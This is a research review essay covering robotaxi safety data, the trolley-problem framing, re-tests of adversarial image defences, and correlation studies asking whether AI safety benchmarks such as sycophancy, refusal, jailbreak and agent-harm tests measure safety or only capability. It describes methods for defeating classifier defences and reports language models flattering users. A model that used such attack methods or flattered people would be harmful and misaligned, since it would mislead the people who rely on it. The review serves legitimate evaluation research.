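The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. For crashes with injuries, the overall reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The study is based on 64 driverless crashes, and the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which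 crashes a reasonable person would have reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure and makes the injury rate look better.

No crash database has a category for moral dilemmas, but if Waymo's count is right, at most about three of its crashes in 271 million miles could have involved the car "choosing" whom to hurt badly. Milder collisions might also have involved such dilemmas. Himmelreich's doubt that cars will ever face such choices looks well founded so far, at least for robotaxis on city streets.

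### Incidents in 2026

One recent crash began almost exactly like Millar's tunnel case, with a child running into the road. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings. On 23 January a nine-year-old got out of a car near a school in Santa Monica and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles, into the path of an empty Waymo car. The Waymo braked, hit the child and stopped almost at once. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said braking cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, as KQED reported in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

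There was no passenger to sacrifice, and braking was plainly the right response. It is harder to say whether 17 mph was slow enough before the car braked. The limit there was 25 mph, but the car was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

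Other incidents involved ordinary traffic rules. On 9 November NHTSA began reviewing whether a software fix had stopped Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) describes an empty car in San Antonio that detected that water on the road might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo cars also entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks.

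In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA complained about driverless cars that had entered active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. The reports do not describe any choice between victims. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that many of these incidents would not appear in crash statistics, because a robotaxi can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

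### Influence on policy

The trolley framing had some effect on the rules for self-driving cars, most clearly in Germany. Rule 9 of the country's 2017 ethics code for automated driving forbids distinctions based on personal features when an accident is unavoidable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving similarly bars a car's accident-avoidance system from weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

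The Moral Machine survey can't have produced rule 9, because the survey's results came out a year after the rule. Martinho and colleagues note that those results conflict with it. But the code addresses the same question as the trolley framing, which is whom a car may single out in an unavoidable accident. The commission probably wouldn't have written a rule about this unless it expected people to worry about such accidents.

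The emphasis soon shifted in Europe, where a European Commission expert group chaired by Bonnefon recommended in 2020 dealing with dilemmas through general principles for distributing risk. American regulators seem to have taken little from the debate. In 2026 NHTSA was updating its rules on brakes, mirrors and windshield wipers to suit cars without drivers. According to *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, it was also speeding up work on its first performance standards for automated vehicles. Its demands on developers that summer were about emergency crews.

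### The framings that followed

The framing most similar to the trolley problem is the distribution of risk. Krügel and Uhl's experiment uses it, as does software that balances risks when planning a car's path. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, the researchers most associated with trolley cases, ran the original surveys and later helped to replace those cases. Martinho and colleagues trace a version of the risk-distribution idea to their 2019 paper.

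Another approach uses traffic law as a guide. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked on it with Ford, explains it in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Every driver owes other road users a duty of care, and may break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, including crossing a double yellow line if the other lane is empty. But it may not swerve into an oncoming driver who has done nothing wrong, even if that might do less harm overall.

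This approach would have given a clear answer in Tempe. The woman was breaking Arizona law by crossing where she did, but the car still should have done everything possible to stop. The approach is less complete when nobody present is at fault, for example when a tree falls across the road and every way around it endangers someone. Gerdes also admits that companies can't avoid the trolley question by saying they don't program for it, because the car will do something in an unavoidable crash whether or not anyone planned it.

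A third group of writers starts from everyday driving situations, such as crossroads, crosswalks with poor visibility, and a police officer waving cars through a red light. Tsipursky wants safety tests to cover such situations and to set limits on what remote helpers may tell a car to do. These situations also involve moral choices. The driving-technology company Mobileye wrote that a car passing parked vehicles should go slowly enough to avoid a child who runs out from behind one. The Waymo car in Santa Monica did not meet that standard. But traffic would be very slow in a city where every car always met it, so somebody has to decide how much delay is worth accepting for a small reduction in danger to children. A robotaxi company makes that decision for its whole fleet, rather than one street at a time as a single driver does.

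### What the framing cost

The trolley framing most clearly misdirected academic ethics. At least 120 of the 238 articles that Martinho and colleagues reviewed brought in the trolley problem. The philosophers who wrote them could have written more about how to supervise test drivers, what companies must tell regulators, or whether the public had agreed to share the road with prototypes, all of which mattered in Tempe or San Francisco. These topics weren't wholly neglected, though. Martinho and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which the engineer Mica Endsley warned that people pay less attention as automation becomes more reliable. A year later, Uber's operator looked down at her phone, and Uber's problem was that it had not acted on this risk.

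There is no good evidence that the trolley framing diverted engineers. The NTSB traced Uber's failures to its safety culture, including a lack of staff with a background in safety management, and did not list time spent on moral dilemmas among the causes. Gerdes says that manufacturers have generally rejected programming cars to decide who lives. His own work with Ford started from ethical questions but produced requirements for following distances and sensible speeds, which engineers need anyway. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, as Martinho and colleagues suggest.

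Gerdes also worries that people who read about this research may think cars already rank human lives by popular vote. This belief would be harmful if it put people off safer cars, but he offers no data on it.

Despite these drawbacks, trolley cases got millions of people interested in how self-driving cars should behave, and they led Germany to settle early that a car may not rank people by age or sex. They also prompted public debate about whether the owner, the manufacturer or the state should decide such things. The weakness was the choice of example, because people argued about trolley cases while Uber decided by itself how long its cars should wait before braking in an emergency. At the time, federal guidance gave regulators no way to evaluate such a system.

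## Re-tested defences against small changes to images

Adversarial examples occupied many machine learning researchers for a decade, whereas there is little evidence that trolley cases changed what engineers worked on. Results on adversarial examples are also easier to check, because anyone with the code for a published defence can attack it again.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that such inputs are easy to make for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many of the proposed defences, gives an example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A leading classifier recognised a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after a barely visible change to the picture, it labelled the cat "guacamole"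 with 99% confidence. Carlini admits that nobody is going to carry out this particular attack, but thinks it shows how easily these models fail in general.

### Robustness as a distance limit

Many early papers never defined how close the altered picture had to be to the original. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, recalls that a 2017 paper he wrote with David Wagner helped make a few mathematical distances the standard ways to measure this closeness. Reviewers at one conference had rejected that paper, partly for having "no real insights". Five years after publication, it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference.

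To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers *x*, one for each colour value of each pixel, and it comes with a correct label *y*. The attacker adds a list of changes *δ*. If *f* is the model and the loss *L* measures how wrong its answer is, the worst an attacker can do is

max L(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

A defender tries to minimize the average of this worst-case loss. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still classifies correctly under attack.

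The norm ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size allowed. The most common choice is the maximum norm, which is the biggest change to any single value. Another is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks. It uses the maximum norm with *ε* = 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most about 3% of its range.

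Suppose a picture has only three values, (0.50, 0.40, 0.30), and the classifier outputs "cat" whenever the score *s* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + *x*₃ is positive. The score is 0.10, so the output is "cat". If an attacker can change each value by up to *ε* = 0.03, they can lower the score most by subtracting 0.03 from the first and third values and adding 0.03 to the second. The picture becomes (0.47, 0.43, 0.27) and the score falls to −0.08, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat". A common loss function, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), rises from 0.64 to 0.73. Changing only one value would not be enough, because that lowers the score by at most 0.09. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an attacker can combine far more small changes.

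In this example we can also prove when an attack must fail. The permitted changes can lower the score by at most 0.03 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.18, so a picture that started with a score of 0.20 would be safe. Researchers call such a proof a certified guarantee. The exact calculation is usually infeasible for a large neural network, so most papers attack the model and report how often the attacks fail. That figure can be far too high, because a better attack may exist.

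The definition was attractive because it was precise and let researchers compare defences on the same pictures with the same *ε*. There was also a standard way to attack. Developers train a network by using gradients to adjust its internal settings in the direction that reduces the loss. An attacker can use the same method to adjust the picture in the direction that increases the loss. And the problem was hard, since undefended models failed almost completely.

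Some limit on the attacker was also necessary. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that an attacker without one can get past practically any defence, for example by replacing the whole picture with another.

### Where the distance and human judgement disagree

The norm is a proxy for what people notice, and it can overstate or understate how noticeable a change is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) warned in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a picture sideways by one pixel, which is hard to see, usually counts as a large change. At a sharp edge between black and white, the move changes a pixel's value by the full range, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 limit.

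A change within the limit can also alter what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that fooled their best model and showed them to three people and GPT-4. They concluded that 727 no longer fitted their original labels, and some clearly showed a different object. A model that labelled these pictures exactly as people do would be marked wrong. The three people all belonged to the research team, so 727 is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a perfect score is the wrong target.

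The definition also describes an unusual attacker. Carlini writes that in many security settings an attacker can make very large changes, or invent a new input from scratch. Real attackers also may not use gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who did. In intrusion detection, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), one reason is that outsiders cannot see inside the deployed model. Successful attackers don't usually publish their methods, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that none use gradients, but it weakens the claim that these defences met an urgent need.

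### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, accepted the distance limits and tested whether the published defences worked within them. They examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof.

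The re-test was close to a controlled experiment because Athalye and colleagues kept each defence's original dataset and limit on how much an image could be changed, and replaced only the attack. If accuracy fell, the attack that the defence's developers had used was too weak.

Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. One of these defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the real encoding but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. The approximation was good enough to find adversarial examples.

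Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its developers had said it was "computationally impossible" for an attack to cover many of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices, and their attack worked every time.

| Defence | Accuracy the developers reported under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
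| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture, for example from patches of clean pictures | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the picture first | 46% | 9% |

The new attacks defeated six defences completely and one partially. The two defences that withstood the attacks both used adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images with the correct labels. The best-known version, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack. Models that added thermometer encoding to this method were less robust, because their developers had trained them against a weak attack.

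The thermometer paper's own results contained a sign of the problem. An attacker who knows more about a defence should never do worse, yet the developers' attack with full knowledge of the defence cut accuracy only to 80%, while pictures designed to fool a different model cut it to 67%.

### Thirteen more defences

Athalye and colleagues recommended that every defence paper include an adaptive evaluation, which tests the defence with attacks designed specifically against it. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

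Tramèr and colleagues then re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them, again within the limits the developers had chosen. Under attack, most of the defended models did no better than a baseline without the defence. The attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

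Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for all defences. But they did not pick them for being easy to break, and they reported on every defence they had initially selected. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues also accepted that some of the underlying ideas might still be useful.

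In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini offers three explanations for the repeated failures. Defences are hard to test properly, especially without a background in security. Each big conference received 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the available experts to review. And researchers who had spent six months on a defence had little reason to try hard to break it, since success would leave them with nothing to publish.

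These problems persisted. In the later talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence from a top computer security conference. The developers' own attack should have lowered the model's accuracy but had raised it, to 100% on the pictures tested. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, tests image defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack. An undefended model classifies 94.78% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under attack. Madry and colleagues' 2018 model scores 44.04% under attack, only about three points less than in Athalye and colleagues' re-test.

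The best score had reached 65.87% by October 2020. Bartoldson and colleagues' model raised it to 73.71% in 2024 and still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* cited the ranking in June 2026. The record therefore rose by about 22 points in the first two or three years and by 8 in the next four. The later gains came partly from larger networks and hundreds of millions of artificial training images, so they may reflect general capability as well as better defences.

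A fixed set of attacks can still overstate a defence's robustness. The second-placed model scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to it lowers the score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the unadjusted scores and therefore names this model as the most robust.

Bunzel mainly examines what models lose when they are made robust, matching 96 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the defended models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate. Developers rarely report this difference, so someone deciding whether to use a defended model may not know how many extra mistakes to expect on ordinary images.

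Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would level off at a score of around 90% regardless of computing power. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips available in 2024. These estimates extrapolate from one family of networks, and a better method could make them irrelevant. The team also found that people would score only about 90% on the attacked pictures, some of which are faulty. But the faulty pictures explain just over a quarter of their model's failures, and removing them raises its score only to 79.49%.

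### A bad definition or bad testing?

The re-tests are strong evidence that the defences were originally tested badly, but they can't show that the definition was bad, because the researchers deliberately worked within it. The re-tests also depended on the definition, since without a fixed *ε* nobody could have said exactly what a defence was supposed to withstand or whether it had failed.

Schwinn and colleagues mostly blame the way researchers tested the defences. They argue that "misaligned research objectives" held the field back, meaning that researchers focused narrowly on improving benchmark numbers and took too little care over how they got them. Later tests found flaws in most of the defences, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Schwinn and colleagues describe the distance limit as incomplete but workable, and they want more problems that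 are this easy to measure.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues make a similar case in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025, published at ICML in 2026). They say progress was slow even on the "toy" problem of small changes to images. Attacks on language models are harder to study, because an attacker can write anything and no formula defines a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues fear another wasted decade. They also discuss the reply that researchers have finally moved from an artificial problem to the real one, and that real problems are messier.

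Carlini's talk suggests a third explanation, that the problem was too hard. The attacker knows everything about the model and can change any pixel. Carlini says the field had made very limited progress after more than nine thousand papers in ten years. The talk was for alignment researchers, and Carlini advised them to avoid problems they could solve only by also solving adversarial examples.

The paper count includes attacks and theory as well as defences, so we can't use it to estimate how much work went into defences that failed. Carlini co-wrote both re-test studies and the paper by Rando and colleagues, so their verdicts are not fully independent. This shared authorship matters little for the experiments, which came with public code, but more for the general judgement that the field made little progress.

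The case against the definition depends on what the research was for. Suppose a classifier never failed within the limit, except on pictures that people would also get wrong. An attacker could still fool it with a larger change, so much of the work of securing a real product would remain. This made the definition a poor one for security research. But the same classifier would be a major advance for someone trying to understand why neural networks make mistakes that no child would make. Rando and colleagues accept both aims and ask researchers to state which one they are pursuing. Many defence papers claimed to improve security while studying a problem better suited to understanding neural networks.

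### What the research achieved

Adversarial training is the clearest success. It raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%, and later improvements raised it to almost 74%. The basic method has survived years of attempts to break it. However, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

Certified guarantees avoid the problem of weak attacks, since a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but they have been much less practical. One model on RobustBench is proven to classify 32.24% of test images correctly under any permitted attack, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Schwinn and colleagues say that most certification methods either don't scale to large datasets or need far more computing power. A proof also covers only changes within *ε*, so any fault in that definition of a small change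 also limits the guarantee.

Researchers also learned to test their own claims. They now have a list of warning signs and a public leaderboard, and they expect a defence to be tested against attacks designed specifically for it. Developers had released their code, or provided it on request, for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. This openness is a large part of why we know so much about the failures. With a vaguer definition of robustness, researchers might have produced just as many bad defences and had no way to expose them.

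These achievements justify starting the research and probably much of what followed, but not concentrating so heavily on one kind of attacker. Carlini regrets not doing more to encourage work on better measures of distance, and wrote in 2022 that the field still hadn't made much progress on them. In 2020 Carlini described how conferences kept rejecting good papers on defences against more limited attackers because reviewers wanted impressive results against every kind of attack. Researchers were therefore already pursuing an alternative, though nobody has measured how much more that work would have achieved with the effort that went into the broken defences.

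## Statistical tests of whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The image defences looked good because their developers had tested them with weak attacks. A safety benchmark can mislead even when its scores are accurate, if those scores mostly reflect something other than safety. Researchers can check for this by giving many models the same tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

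### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models and twelve ordinary capability tests, including school maths problems and medical exam questions. They arranged the scores in a table with a row per model and a column per test, then rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate. A model's capability score is its value on the table's first principal component, the combination of tests along which the models differ most. This component explained 70.8% of the variance in the table, and capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model to 4.85 for the best.

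In the last step, Ren and colleagues compared the models' capability with their safety on each safety benchmark. They reversed the benchmark's scores where necessary so that higher meant safer, then measured how well the ranking of models by safety agreed with the ranking by capability. They call this rank correlation (Spearman's) the capabilities correlation. It is 100% if the rankings match perfectly, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

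Five invented models are enough to do the calculation by hand, with two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Maths, rescaled | Knowledge, rescaled | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | −1.41 | −0.71 | −1.5 | 55 | 62 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.5 | 60 | 66 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.0 | 52 | 48 |
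| D | 70 | 45 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 71 | 51 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 78 | 40 |

Model A's maths score is 20 points below the average, and the standard deviation is 14.1, so its rescaled score is −20/14.1 = −1.41. Its rescaled score on the other test is −0.71. When there are only two rescaled tests and they correlate positively, the first principal component gives each a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71. A's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.41 − 0.71) = −1.5.

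From lowest to highest, the capability ranks of A to E are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, and their truthfulness ranks are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9, or 90%.

For resistance to flattery, the ranks are 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1. The squared differences add up to 30, which gives a correlation of −50%. A company could expect a better truthfulness score just from training a more capable model, but doing so would probably worsen its score for resistance to flattery.

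### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues found both patterns in real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the true answer where many people believe a false one | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
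| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text adventures without seeking power or doing harm | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. They also found that intuitive arguments from alignment theory were a poor way to predict which benchmarks these were.

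The list of safety tests includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers used them in experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA later became a standard target for capability research. MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capabilities. This supports the worry that capable models look aligned because people prefer clever answers.

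The highest correlations are mostly for tests of what a model knows, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. A model can know that flattery is dishonest and still flatter people. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction as a possible explanation for the difference in correlations, but warn against relying on it without measuring. The part of ETHICS about duties had a correlation of only 38.8%.

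A strongly negative correlation needs more careful interpretation than Ren and colleagues give it. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and its biology section had a correlation of −87.5%. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP a poor tool for safetywashing because more capable models do worse on it. They are right, but the figure also means that ranking different models by WMDP largely ranks them from least to most knowledgeable. The test is more informative for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model.

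### How a scoring rule changes what a test measures

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model gets about 70% of its answers right when it is 70% confident in them. Ren and colleagues scored calibration in two ways and got opposite results.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence in its chosen answer and *a* is how often it is right at that level of confidence, the score splits into two parts:

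Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*).

Only the first part measures calibration, and the second shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another is always 95% confident but is right only 90% of the time, so it scores 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. The overconfident model gets a much lower, and therefore better, score than the perfectly calibrated one. RMS calibration error, the square root of the first part, ranks them correctly, with 0 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

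Among the chat models, the Brier ranking had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error. The separation was less clear on two other question sets, where the RMS correlations were 47.9% and 38.6%. The Brier score is still reasonable for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

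The correlation for TruthfulQA changed similarly, falling from 81.2% to 32.8% when the chat models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged only whether the answers were true. A model can do well on that version by declining to comment. When the score also required informative answers, the correlation rose to 72.9%.

### Safety tests with the same label

The 2024 study compared each safety test with capability but not with other safety tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did both, running 56 benchmarks on 53 models, about half of them released after October 2024. Desai and colleagues labelled each benchmark with a concept such as bias, refusal or reasoning. Two tests of bias should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than a test of bias and a test of reasoning. They left out four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four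 with formatting problems, so their main results cover 48.

Capability tests with the same label mostly agreed, but many pairs of safety tests with the same label did not. Correlations between tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of the same concept. This supports the 2024 finding on a larger and newer set of models. It also means that a safety score may not measure the same thing as another score with the same name, even if it is independent of capability.

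BBQ is a test of social bias, but its scores may also reflect reasoning ability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation of BBQ accuracy was 0.15 higher with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

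Tests also ranked models more similarly when they shared a scoring format. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted this similarity about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. When Desai and colleagues grouped formats only by whether an AI judge scored the test, the effect of the concept disappeared.

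Even well-built tests can agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues compare safety concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that needn't rise and fall together. Their analysis of the tests also didn't control for general capability. Still, a buyer can't assume that a model with a good score on one bias test would do well on another.

### One refusal score, several behaviours

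Even a single benchmark can mix different behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that reports one overall safety score. Four of its datasets plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which leaves little difference between models to study. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

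If a single tendency to refuse explained the HarmBench results, one number per model should be enough to predict which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues tested this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

*P* = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the model's tendency to refuse, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates models, and *σ* converts the result into a probability. They fitted several versions to the answers of 81 models on 398 items, hiding a fifth of the answers each time and then predicting them.

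Describing each model with three numbers, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, gave better predictions than using a single number. The average prediction error (log-loss) was 0.258 with three numbers and 0.322 with the best single-number version. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on having memorised it. Without them, separating the other two kinds of request reduced the error much less, from 0.293 to 0.278.

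The 100 copyright items can change the overall score a great deal. A model that failed all of them but refused every other harmful request would score about 75%. A model that passed them all but failed a third of the other items, which include requests about cybercrime and chemical weapons, would get about the same score, though the two models would pose very different dangers. The analysis applies to scores from HELM's two AI judges, and HarmBench's original scoring method might give a different pattern.

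### Tests of agents

Newer safety benchmarks often test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models.

In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model identifies. If a fraction *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

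AgentHarm has almost the opposite problem to safetywashing. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the less capable models, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 that Wang and colleagues could compare on three benchmarks. But it was the least discerning model on R-Judge, where it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

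Some results were more reassuring. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. General knowledge predicted how often agents succeeded at ordinary tasks, but hardly predicted resistance to jailbreaks in the original group of models.

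### Objections to using correlations

A good safety test can have a high capabilities correlation. If more capable models give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, scores on an accurate test of this will rise with capability, and the test will still measure safety. Ren and colleagues accept this point, and their argument is mainly about where to put effort. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), they advise safety researchers to leave such problems to capability researchers and work on those that more capable models will still have.

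That advice assumes the problem would have shrunk without safety work, which a correlation can't establish. A commenter on the post, shash42, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, either of which could explain their better scores. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations don't show causes.

Successful safety research could make a benchmark look worse by this standard. adamk and colleagues hope for training methods that improve safety together with capability. If every company adopted such a method, the benchmark's correlation with capabilities would rise, and a later critic might conclude that the benchmark had measured only capability. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to train similar models with and without the method.

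Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that a correlation doesn't show how much a score rises. The truthfulness scores in the invented example could be 60.1, 60.2, 60.0, 60.3 and 60.4 with the same 90% correlation, but nobody could advertise the difference between 60.0 and 60.4 as a breakthrough. The slope, or how many points a model gains for a given increase in capability, matters more for safetywashing. adamk largely agreed and said the team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure.

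A low correlation with capability is no evidence of a benchmark's quality either, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. Attacks that make small changes to images are a more serious example. Across models trained to resist such attacks, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −41.8% between robustness and ordinary accuracy. By their standard, robustness was a distinct safety property, and a company couldn't have improved it just by making its classifier more accurate. But the attacks still represented a very unusual attacker. A capabilities correlation can show that a score mostly measures capability, but not whether the rest of what it measures is worth improving.

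The choice of models can also change the result. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found an apparent trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise harmless records. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random samples of seven from the 18, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 2024 study tested 26 models, but eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so it had fewer than 26 independent cases. Its models also ranged from tiny to very large for the time, which makes a link with capability easier to find than among the few leading models a customer is likely to compare. Desai and colleagues addressed part of this concern by analysing older and newer models separately, and found similar patterns in both groups.

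### Who uses the benchmarks

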